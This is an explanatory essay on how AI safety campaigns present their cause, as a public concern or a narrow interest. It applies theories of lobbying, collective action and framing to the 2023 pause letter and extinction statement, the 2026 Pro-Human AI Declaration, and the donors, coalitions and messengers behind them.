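# How AI safety campaigns present their cause: as a public concern or a narrow interest

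## What it means to present a cause as everyone's concern

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to win laws or public support for limiting severe risks from advanced AI. It reached mainstream politics in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Since then, advocacy groups have had to decide who should speak for them, and whether to speak as specialists who see a particular danger or on behalf of the general public. Their opponents describe the cause as the project of a few donors, companies and believers.

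In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) most prominently featured two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive also signed. The list under the center's *Statement on AI Risk* labeled signatories as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures".

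*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appeared almost three years later with different signatories, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), the teachers' and actors' unions, the parents' group Parents RISE! and church bodies. Its preamble and principles do not use the word "extinction", but one principle would prohibit developing superintelligence, AI that outdoes humans in every domain, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the researchers who signed in 2023, signed again.

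### The terms

A frame is a campaign's account of what the problem is, whom it harms, who is to blame and what should be done. This definition follows *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which describes framing as selecting some parts of a situation and making them prominent to promote a particular problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy. A text need not include all four. The 2023 statement identified a problem and ranked its seriousness but named no culprit and proposed no specific law, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign. The 2026 declaration blames the companies in a "race to replace" people, and its remedies are as specific as criminal penalties for executives.

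Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the description counted lives saved (200 for certain, or a one-in-three chance of saving everyone), 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by deaths (400 for certain, or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die), 22% chose the certain option. AI campaigns rarely present the same facts in different ways like this. A video about chatbots and children and a video about extinction contain different facts about different harms, so audiences may respond differently because of the facts rather than the presentation.

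A public-interest frame presents a policy as good for people in general. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes an example from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. He called the declaration's supporters "ordinary Americans who are fighting for a human future".

A sectional interest is a stake that one limited group holds, such as an industry, a profession or a circle of donors. The encyclopedia entry *Interest Groups and Interests* separates sectional groups, which represent specific parts of society, from groups that act for a cause. Another entry, *Public Interest Group*, classifies a group by whether the benefits it seeks would "ostensibly" reach beyond its own members, as cleaner air does. PauseAI, a protest group that wants AI development to pause, meets this test because a pause that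 prevented a catastrophe would protect members and non-members alike. The actors' union is a sectional group because its members' livelihoods depend on what AI replaces, though it can still back a policy that helps everyone.

There is no agreed test for what is in the public interest. *Framing "the Public Interest"* (Ihlen, Raknes and colleagues, 2018), which compares business campaigns in four European countries, collects several definitions. The journalist Walter Lippmann defined the public interest as whatever people would choose if they saw clearly and acted without self-interest. A procedural definition holds that it is whatever emerges from open debate in legitimate institutions. These two definitions can give different answers about AI. A few dozen researchers could be right about the public interest by Lippmann's definition even if most voters were indifferent, but under the procedural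 one their view is a claim like anyone else's until a legislature has debated it. Ihlen and colleagues also warn that if lobbyists can present anything as being in the public interest, the phrase becomes meaningless.

A messenger is the person or group that delivers a message to an audience, as distinct from whoever wrote it or paid for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a viral video about superhuman AI in which Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders. Ladish was a messenger in that video.

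Coalition breadth is the range of interests and politics among the groups that back the same demand. The length of a signature list is a poor measure of it. More than 200 organisations endorsed the declaration, but that total includes a Beijing law firm, a sports-photography site and several names that appear twice. The declaration's breadth comes from a few groups that rarely sign the same list, such as the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

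Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, which is separate from their opinion about it. In the pollster David Shor's figures from autumn 2026, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime, even after its salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

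### Who benefits, who pays, who speaks, and in what words

The debate over whether AI safety is a narrow interest involves four separate questions: who would benefit from the policy, who pays for the campaign, who speaks for it, and how its supporters word their case. People in the debate often treat an answer to one as an answer to all four.

A campaign's funders, spokespeople and beneficiaries can be different groups, as the Future of Life Institute's push in early 2026 shows. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, helped to coordinate a declaration making that demand. The institute, which has about 35 staff, also funded an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million across five states. But the declaration's best-known supporters came from outside the institute. They included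 Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, pastors and actors. The wording was about children, jobs and family. If the danger is real and the rules work, everyone benefits, including people who have never heard of the institute. Otherwise, nearly everyone loses something from slower progress.

A messenger's views can differ even more from those of the group paying for the message. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns on extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. It sponsored an episode of SciShow, presenter Hank Green's YouTube science channel, that drew 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes the various positions seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

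A campaign's public arguments can also differ from its sponsor's own reasons. Leicht, a policy writer critical of the tactic, described advertisements that the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran in 2026 against Representative Lori Trahan in a dispute over a draft federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws. By Leicht's account, the advertisements left out the draft's merits for safety and focused on civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings.

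The same questions apply to the industry's side. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the network around Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates, and must disclose its donors). Its large donors include two venture capitalists and OpenAI's president. It argues that AI will bring abundance for all and that regulation would entrench established firms and help China. The donors stand to gain from light regulation, which is a good reason to check their claims closely. But their interest doesn't settle whether faster AI would make most people better off, just as the Future of Life Institute's budget doesn't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous.

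### Who takes part

Research-based safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety and Ladish's Palisade Research, study and publicise severe risks. Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop the AI Race hold street demonstrations, which have so far been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at a March 2026 protest in San Francisco at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. Child-safety groups and labour unions approach AI through harms people already face or expect soon, such as lost jobs, damage to children and higher electricity bills. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, also put present harms first, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction, as WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) noted. AI companies and their staff fund political groups on both sides. OpenAI's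 president helps fund Leading the Future, while Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates who favour binding rules.

Many of the research groups are funded by donors linked to effective altruism, a philosophy and movement about 15 years old. Its followers try to find the ways of doing good that achieve the most for a given amount of money or time, and then act on them. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, lists impartiality among its principles. Under this principle, people who live near the giver or resemble them have no greater claim to help, and animals and future generations count too. Followers look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. AI risk looked large to them because a catastrophe could cut off all later generations, and neglected because so few people worked on it. The movement's most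 influential funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

People use the label "effective altruist" loosely. WVIA applies it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early voice on extinction from AI. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, instead traces Yudkowsky to a separate "rationalist" community that has had long and sometimes bitter disagreements with Open Philanthropy. Justen disclosed working for an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepted that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but said that global health and development had received much more money for many years.

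### Why the choice is hard for this cause

AI safety began among people who wanted advanced AI. Justen's account starts around 1995 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists whose members included the teenage Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible and turned to its dangers only in the following years. In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor who gave them their first major funding. In 2021 seven senior staff left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leaders on safety, and founded Anthropic, now one of its main competitors. The people warning about AI and the people building it came from the same circles, and some did both.

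Choosing a messenger is awkward because lawmakers and reporters want to hear from someone who has seen the systems from inside, and that person has usually worked for a company the law would regulate. In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. One can read the letter as testimony against the signers' own financial interest. The Stanford Review, a student paper hostile to the movement, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which treated the letter as one step in a premeditated campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now warns about extinction risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reticent about rules that would hurt those companies.

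The way effective altruists choose causes also makes it harder to present AI safety as everyone's concern. They concede in their own introduction that a search for neglected problems will lead, almost by definition, to unconventional ones, and a cause that few people work on seldom already has public support. The people who do work on it also tend to develop their own jargon. Ladish told a room of content creators in Berkeley that words like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to outsiders.

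For about a decade, wealthy donors took the cause to elites in laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campaigns turned to a mass audience only recently. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction risk lowest among its worries about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. Campaigners who want to speak for the public will therefore spend much of their time on subjects other than extinction, the danger that brought many of them to the cause, and will work with allies who may not believe in that danger. Those allies also want different laws. At a Washington conference in September 2026, Sanders called for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and an end to Chinese access to American AI.

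### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Research on lobbying in other fields compares many policy disputes and can show how often groups with public-interest frames or broad coalitions get the outcome they want. But it is hard to separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the group using it. Farmers talk about farming and conservationists talk about nature because of who they are, whether or not they expect it to persuade anyone. Records of donations and employment can establish that a campaign's backers have a stake in the outcome, but not that the stake explains their views.

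Surveys measure people's opinions and, when pollsters ask them to rank issues, how important they consider each one. The answers depend heavily on the question. Entman cites a finding that most of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when pollsters stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when pollsters stressed public health. This is a reason for caution with polls used in a campaign, such as the survey of 1,004 likely voters on the declaration's own web page, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

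Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers randomly assign people to different messages or messengers and compare the responses. Most measure opinion shortly after a single exposure, without a reply from opponents. Fights in legislatures and courts do include opponents, and they show which demands survived opposition and who supported those demands, but each is a single case with many causes. Elections have the same weakness. Two populist, union-friendly AI groups targeted ten candidates in the November 2026 general election, and all ten lost. But most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage cautioned that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

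## What research on lobbying predicts, and what it has found in other fields

Long before AI, temperance campaigners, farmers, consumer advocates and opponents of nuclear weapons had to choose between campaigning as an interested party and speaking for everybody. Since the 1950s, political scientists, economists and sociologists have tried to explain who wins these campaigns and why. Many based their theories on American disputes between an industry and its critics. Disputes over AI laws often look similar, so these theories make fairly definite predictions about them, though some of their assumptions fit AI badly.

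### Bringing in the audience

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, a lecture to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) argued that the outcome of a dispute depends on who takes part. If Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry steps in, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. People who expect to win a small fight therefore try to keep it small, and people who are losing one appeal to outsiders. Schattschneider called these strategies the "privatization" and "socialization" of conflict, and noticed that each has its own vocabulary. Talk of free enterprise, privacy, local control or thrift suggests that outsiders should keep out, while talk of justice or equality gives them a reason to join.

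A public-interest frame works the same way as the talk of justice. An AI company's managers and engineers usually decide how much to test a model before releasing it. Once a campaign describes that decision as a risk to everyone, every voter has some standing to object. So a campaign should want a public-interest frame most when it is losing among insiders. AI safety groups had less need for a mass audience while laboratories and officials were listening to them.

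Harry may take Dick's side. A worker who expects AI to replace her might support limits on it, while a neighbour who is building a data centre might not. Schattschneider's lecture gives no way to predict which side newcomers will join, and it contains no measurements. He presented his view as a way of looking at politics that people adopt because it is suggestive and that nobody can prove.

Schattschneider added that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict is to leave it without an arena or a public body with the power to act. A federal law that overrode state AI laws and put nothing in their place would have that effect. He expected local control to keep fights small and national politics to make them bigger. Preemption would reverse this pattern, because a campaign can seek a hearing in fifty state legislatures, and one federal act could close off all of them.

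He also thought the worst danger to a cause comes from bigger, unrelated conflicts that draw away the public's attention, rather than from its direct opponents. That is a serious problem for AI campaigns, given how low AI ranked in David Shor's figures.

### Why the few organise and the many do not

Schattschneider assumed that outsiders would sometimes join in, but the economist Mancur Olson explained why they usually don't. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) showed that a group with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, contrary to what people had long assumed, even if every member is rational and they all agree on what they want. A member of a large group keeps her money because she knows that one more contribution will make no noticeable difference and that she will enjoy the result whether or not she helped to pay for it.

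In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) explained that when a group's members are all alike, each receives an equal share of whatever her own effort wins for the group. Her share is a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. If an action costs *c* and brings the group a total benefit *B*, one of its *n* members will take that action alone only if *B*/*n* is greater than *c*. As *n* grows, *B*/*n* approaches zero.

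Olson saw two ways to solve this problem. If the group is small enough, its members can bargain with one another, because each can see what the others do. A large group needs "selective incentives", his term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A union may make membership a condition of employment, and a doctors' association may offer its members journals and insurance. People join for the job or the insurance, and the organisation's lobbying is a by-product.

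This explains why industries lobby so much. Olson quoted Schattschneider's count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers, who number in the millions, had almost nothing comparable.

But Olson did not think that business always wins. An industry of a few firms has disproportionate power over a tariff or a tax loophole, where it is normally the only organised group. Business as a whole has as much trouble organising as any other large group. The National Association of Manufacturers drew about half its money from around 5% of its members and failed to stop measures it opposed; some people regarded its support as a "kiss of death". When a question divides the whole country, an industry also faces unions and other large organisations. AI companies should therefore do best when a dispute looks technical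 and worst when it looks national, which is close to what Schattschneider would have said.

Nearly everyone would gain from preventing an AI catastrophe. Olson listed the "multitudes with an interest in peace" among the groups that suffer in silence, and people with an interest in avoiding such a catastrophe seem to belong on the same list. If so, the small size of AI protests is weak evidence about whether the public would benefit from what the protesters want.

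The theory also predicts that when members of a group want a shared good to different degrees, the one who wants it most will pay for it and the rest will enjoy it for free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", and he saw it in military alliances as well as cartels. We would therefore expect a cause to depend on a few very rich donors if its benefits were public and most beneficiaries contributed nothing. We would expect the same if the cause were those donors' private project, so we can't tell which is true of AI safety from the concentration of its funding.

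Members of large groups will support a shared goal when doing so takes almost no money or effort. Olson borrowed an example from Samuel Johnson, who said that the English of his day would have voted to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not have given twenty shillings for it. Answering a pollster takes even less effort than voting. Surveys can therefore find strong majorities for AI regulation even when few people join protests, and a campaign may do better to ask its sympathisers for a vote than for a subscription.

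A campaign can also borrow members from organisations that already have them. Olson mentioned that the Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol, drew its main support from Protestant churches, though he doubted that his theory did justice to religious motives. The unions and church bodies that endorsed the 2026 declaration appeal to AI safety groups for the same reason, but their members joined for wages or worship. A union president's signature shows that the leadership agrees, and perhaps that the members don't mind, but it is weak evidence that the members would spend an evening on AI safety.

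### Wilson's table, and a law on safety reports

Olson's argument is about the size of groups. The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to laws. He sorted policies into four types, according to whether their costs fall on a few people or on many, and whether their benefits do. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, traced how Wilson developed the scheme in the 1970s. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of a later book by Wilson, gave the names people now use for the four types. The AI policies in the last column of the table illustrate each type.

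| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name | What to expect | An AI policy of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Two organised sides bargain, and each keeps trying to reopen the deal | A rule that studios need an actor's consent to copy her voice |
| Many | A few | Client politics | The beneficiaries work quietly and meet little opposition | A tax break for data centres |
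| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Somebody stirs up the public against a named wrongdoer | Compulsory safety reports from a few large AI developers |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Little organised conflict; general beliefs about government matter most | A retraining scheme that general taxation pays for |

By Olson's logic, laws in the third row, where a few people pay and many benefit, should hardly ever pass. Yet Congress passed car-safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised firms. Wilson argued that organised groups can seldom put a new policy on the agenda by themselves. It usually takes a dramatic event, an unusual leader, a new political elite or the slow effect of ideas in the media. Politicians then see that they have much to gain and little to lose by taking up the issue.

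Suppose a law requires the five largest AI developers to publish reports on the dangers of their models and what they are doing about them. In this invented example, the law costs each company $20 million a year in staff time, legal risk and delay, and is worth $2 a year to each of 250 million adults. The total benefit is $500 million a year and the total cost is $100 million, so on these numbers the law should pass.

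Any one of the five companies would gain by spending up to $20 million to defeat the bill, even if the other four did nothing. Because there are only five, they can also easily agree to share the cost. No adult has reason to spend more than $2, even if her money were certain to decide the matter, and in fact it would decide nothing. The companies will hire lobbyists, and most of the public won't notice that the bill exists.

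Selfish people don't organise against a disaster just because it is large. If the law were worth $2,000 to each adult because it made a catastrophe less likely, its total value would be $500 billion. But a voter who gave $100 to the campaign would still make almost no difference to the result, and she would get her $2,000 worth of protection whether or not she gave.

Olson allowed for one exception, in a footnote about utopian movements. If people believe that a benefit is close to infinite, even a minuscule increase in its probability can be worth a real sacrifice. He was thinking of heavens on earth, but a person who counts all future generations equally, as many effective altruists do, might reason the same way about extinction. The theory therefore predicts that a small group of believers and their donors will organise for the law, the developers will organise against it, and the general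 public will watch, which is roughly how the dispute began.

Each side's best frame follows from the same table. Supporters should present the benefits as reaching as many people as possible and the costs as falling on as few as possible, for example by saying that a law makes everyone safer and requires paperwork only from a few very rich companies. According to Gustavsson's account of Wilson, campaigns for laws like this usually focus on an "evil" and try to give it the face of a corporation, an industry or a victim. The 2026 declaration fits this pattern much better than the 2023 statement does, because a parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot can testify before a committee, while extinction has no victims who could. Safety groups are therefore under pressure to talk about everyday harms, independent of polling results.

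Opponents should do the reverse. They can present the costs as widespread, by arguing that the bill would delay new medicines, raise prices or help China, and the benefits as narrow, by arguing that it really serves established companies, professional auditors or the donors behind the safety groups. If both arguments succeed, the bill moves from the third row of the table to the second and looks like a favour to a special interest. Leading the Future uses both arguments. Supporters who reply that small companies are exempt are trying to show that the costs fall on few companies, which would move the bill back to the third row.

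Much of the argument over AI safety's motives is therefore arguably about which row of the table a law belongs in. Wording alone can't settle that, because who pays is partly a matter of fact. Requiring every small company to hire an outside auditor would impose costs on many people, however supporters described it.

Wilson also argued that such campaigns find it hard to compromise because giving ground loses some of the moral appeal that brought in supporters. If a safety group tells the public that a company is gambling with everyone's lives, and then accepts a bill that requires an annual report from the company, it will have to justify the compromise to its supporters.

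### Where the table fits AI badly

Peter Schuck, a legal scholar whose objection DeLong repeated, asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will get the benefits. This is usually the case with AI. If severe risks are small, a reporting law mainly benefits the people who write and check the reports, but if those risks are large, it benefits everybody, including the companies' own staff and shareholders. The two sides often disagree about who would benefit because they disagree about how large the danger is, which studies of interest groups cannot settle.

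Gustavsson raised a different difficulty, which is that costs and benefits have to be measured from some starting point, and people choose different ones. His example was a proposal to cut Sweden's marginal tax rate for one income bracket from 65% to 60%. The new rate still takes a lot from that bracket compared with having no income tax, but compared with the old rate it benefits a few at the expense of the many, which is how the politicians saw it. An AI company and a safety group could likewise agree about every figure and still disagree about who is asking for a favour. The company may treat the present lack of rules as normal and see any duty to report as a burden. The safety group may start from the rules for aircraft or medicines and see the lack of rules for AI as a privilege.

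The worked example also assumed that the five companies want the same thing, but they may not. Wilson drew on sources for what he called the "self-interest" theory, in which an industry sometimes uses the law to put burdens on rivals. A developer that already publishes long safety reports would spend little to comply with the new law and might welcome its competitors having to spend more. Anthropic's donation to Public First Action could reflect that motive, a concern for safety, or both.

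The conflict over a law continues after it passes. Wilson distinguished the politics of a new law from the politics of changing it later, because people soon take most new government powers for granted. Public attention would probably fade, while the five companies would keep their lawyers. What the agency does depends partly on which disaster its officials most fear. DeLong, drawing on Wilson's book, contrasted the Food and Drug Administration, whose officials feared approving another thalidomide more than they feared the deaths of patients waiting for a drug, with the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose officials feared the bankruptcy of a big airline. An AI regulator could resemble either agency. Wilson rejected the idea that regulators simply end up serving the industries they regulate, and thought a single explanation of regulatory politics was about as useful as a single explanation of disease.

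### Bootleggers and Baptists

A law can have both idealists and profiteers behind it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, named this combination after two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws openly on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, like them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer.

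Yandle came to the idea after 1976, when he joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it and that some industries were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competition and new technology, and that this works best where there is a real public concern to address. DeLong cited a book from the same period in which Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the Clean Air Act had become a multibillion-dollar bail-out for producers of high-sulphur coal.

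Critics of AI safety groups have borrowed the "bootleggers and Baptists" label. The theory predicts that a law backed by both idealists and people who profit from it will be easier to pass, harder to repeal and possibly worse in its details than one that only idealists wanted. It doesn't imply that such a law is a bad one, and the bootleggers' profits are not evidence that alcohol is harmless or that the Baptists are insincere.

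The details of a law are therefore more informative than whether some company supports it. If a large developer supports the reporting law because it hopes to hold back smaller rivals, it should want the duty to cover everyone and the form to match the report it already writes. A law that applies only to the largest developers would do little for that purpose, though it could still help one of them against another. The theory doesn't predict how often bootleggers get their way. Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude" in his 1999 article *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

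### What a frame has to do

The theories so far explain who has a reason to act, and they treat words mostly as a means of recruiting allies. Sociologists who study protest movements have looked more closely at the words. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews this research and identifies three tasks of a frame: identifying a problem and who is to blame for it (diagnosis), proposing a solution (prognosis), and giving people a reason to do something themselves (motivation). The first two resemble Entman's definition. The third is an important addition because people can agree with a cause without working for it.

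Disagreement over what to blame causes the most trouble. In the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, peace groups agreed about the danger but quarrelled bitterly about its cause. They variously blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the Soviet Union and the United States. The choice mattered because what people blame limits which solutions look reasonable to them. Someone who blames the defence industry will not be satisfied with an arms treaty alone. Members of the AI coalition blame a similar range of causes. A campaigner who blames a few reckless companies can accept a law that restrains them, while one who thinks the technology itself is uncontrollable will want it stopped in China too.

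Movements also split over remedies. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States divided into abolitionists, who wanted to end it, and litigators, who tried to save individual clients. They disagreed about methods but recognised that they needed each other. Groups that want a pause in AI development and groups that want safety reports could settle into a similar arrangement, although a legislator who supports the reports may dislike having allies who call the reports useless.

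In the nuclear case, Benford identified four kinds of reason that activists gave for taking part: the danger was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and action was a duty. The more the activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less they felt able to affect it. They responded by appealing to duty, which doesn't depend on the odds of success. Benford observed only one movement, and the finding concerns the activists rather than the public who heard their message. Still, extinction from AI resembles nuclear war closely enough that a campaign about it should probably tell people what they can do.

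In *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, Snow and Benford returned to their idea of frame alignment, the process by which a person's interests and beliefs come to fit with an organisation's goals. One form is frame bridging, in which a campaign links two compatible frames whose supporters have had no connection. A safety group might tell parents that the company whose chatbot harmed a child also admits it can't fully control its next model, which would give the parents a reason to care about that model.

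A campaign that uses another issue to build support for AI safety has to address both. The advertisements against Lori Trahan that Leicht criticised left out AI safety. Such advertisements may win the immediate fight, but the people they persuade learn nothing about severe risks and have no particular reason to help when the next bill concerns a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### What researchers have found

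For years, most research on framing described the frames that movements had used. A researcher can easily find a successful movement, describe its frame and credit the frame with the success. Benford (1997), who had helped develop framing theory, was among those who called for more systematic studies.

The sociologists Daniel Cress and David Snow compared 15 American organisations that campaigned on behalf of homeless people to see how their frames related to their results. They found that clear diagnoses and remedies were the most important factor in whether a group achieved its goals. Groups with clear frames named the conditions in shelters and called on the people running the shelters to improve them, while groups with unclear frames named "homelessness" as the problem and blamed "the government". With 15 cases, it is hard to rule out that better organisations wrote clearer frames and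 would have succeeded anyway. The groups with clear frames may also have done better because improving a shelter is easier than ending homelessness. Similarly, a demand for safety reports from named companies is easier to meet than a demand that humanity keep control of AI.

Evidence from a larger sample points in a similar direction. In *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, Ketelaars (2016) used surveys of more than 5,000 participants in 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to compare their reasons for protesting with the frames of the organisations behind the protests. Protesters were more likely to share an organisation's frame if it dealt with everyday life and blamed a specific culprit than if it was abstract or distant.

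That is awkward for a campaign about future superintelligence, but less so than it looks, because everyone in the sample had already decided to demonstrate. The study shows which of the organisers' ideas their supporters repeated, but it gives no direct evidence about people who stayed at home, let alone legislators. A sincere protester may also have had her own everyday reasons before she read a leaflet. And people don't always blame the target a campaign chooses. Benford and Snow described a survey of Dutch farmers who held the European Union responsible for their difficulties but were angry with their own government. Voters who dislike what AI is doing to their jobs could likewise end up angry with their employers or Congress rather than with the AI developers.

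Research on professional lobbyists suggests that they choose their words to suit the listener. Heike Klüver, Christine Mahoney and Marc Opper, who studied lobbying of the European Commission, found that groups framed issues differently depending on the type of group and the department it was addressing. Daniel Naurin found that business lobbyists used arguments about the public good in private as well as in public. Officials need reasons they can defend to others, so a company that wants a favour has to explain how it would benefit someone else. If this holds for AI, public-spirited language from companies and safety groups is weak evidence about their motives, because anyone who wanted to persuade an official would use it.

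The identity of the speaker may matter less to the public than campaigners suppose. In survey experiments on interest groups, Andreas Dür found that the arguments people read affected their opinions more than the name of the group making them. This might be only limited comfort to an AI safety group with an unpopular donor, because respondents in an experiment read what the researcher gives them. Outside an experiment, the messenger affects whether people hear the argument at all, and opponents will draw attention to the donor. Experiments with AI messengers test the question more directly.

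Whether a broad coalition helps depends more on the circumstances. Wiebke Marie Junk compared lobbying coalitions in several European countries and found that diverse coalitions did better on high-salience issues, while coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure ones. A plausible reason is that a broad alliance shows politicians that a measure has wide support, which matters most when voters are watching, but its members have to spend time agreeing with each other. In the United States, Geoffrey Lorenz found that congressional committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters came from a wide range of interests. But a bill that gets considered is still far from becoming law, and bills that many kinds of group like may be less controversial to begin with.

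For an AI safety group, the value of an alliance with unions, churches and conservatives should depend on the bill. A few like-minded specialists may do better alone in a dispute over the wording of a reporting rule that no newspaper will cover. The alliance should be more useful in a vote on whether to override every state's AI laws, because both parties' voters may hear about it and the companies will have to make their case to those voters.

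## How AI safety campaigns have presented themselves, and who has spoken for them

AI safety groups had hardly any unions, churches or conservatives on their side when they first addressed a mass audience in 2023. Scientists and technology executives signed their early statements. Campaign documents are good evidence of how the groups wanted people to see the problem and whom they chose as spokespeople, but can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

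### Two statements from experts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to one that outsiders could verify. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The letter also proposed longer-term work for lawmakers, including creating new regulators and establishing liability for harm.

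The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". It blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and singled out no company, though it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The word "extinction" does not appear in its main text. Within a few lines, it asked whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether to build minds that might replace us. Its first footnote cited both a paper by Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of language models and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The letter thus combined everyday harms with severe risks before later campaigns did.

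By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The hundred or so signatories that the institute displayed were mainly professors. They also included three DeepMind researchers and some founders and executives, such as Elon Musk and the heads of Stability AI and Getty Images. None of those displayed represented a union, a church or a parents' group.

The organisers of an open letter have limited control over who speaks for it. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged at the end of March that people had maliciously added false names before the launch, and that the genuine signers did not all agree with every word. Musk, perhaps the best-known signer, later founded his own AI laboratory, as Dawn noted.

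Ten weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, an idea that came from the AI professor David Krueger. The center kept it short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a single sentence would let experts see how many others shared that concern. In a press release with a headline about "Top AI Scientists", the center called the signers a "historic coalition of AI experts", joined by philosophers, climate scientists and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. In 2023, then, the center used "coalition" to mean people from a range of academic disciplines. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the period before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists were discussing what they might be about to create.

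Hendrycks also said in the release that people needed to deal with misinformation and other immediate problems. But the signers' authority came from knowing the technology and, in several cases, from building it. The release mentioned ordinary Americans once, as poll respondents.

### A demand for prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went much further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In 2023 the institute had wanted experts to write the safety rules but had not made public support a condition.

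The institute's site now dates the launch release to March 2026. In the release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) listed economic displacement first among the dangers, then the loss of freedoms, dignity and national security, and finally "even the possibility of human extinction". Hardin blamed technology companies working without guardrails or public consent. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity for permission, and added "We did", referring to a poll the institute had run.

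Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, used that poll to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. According to the release, 5% supported the unregulated status quo and 64% wanted to hold superintelligence back until scientists agreed it was safe. Tegmark's 95% apparently also included everyone who was unsure or wanted something in between.

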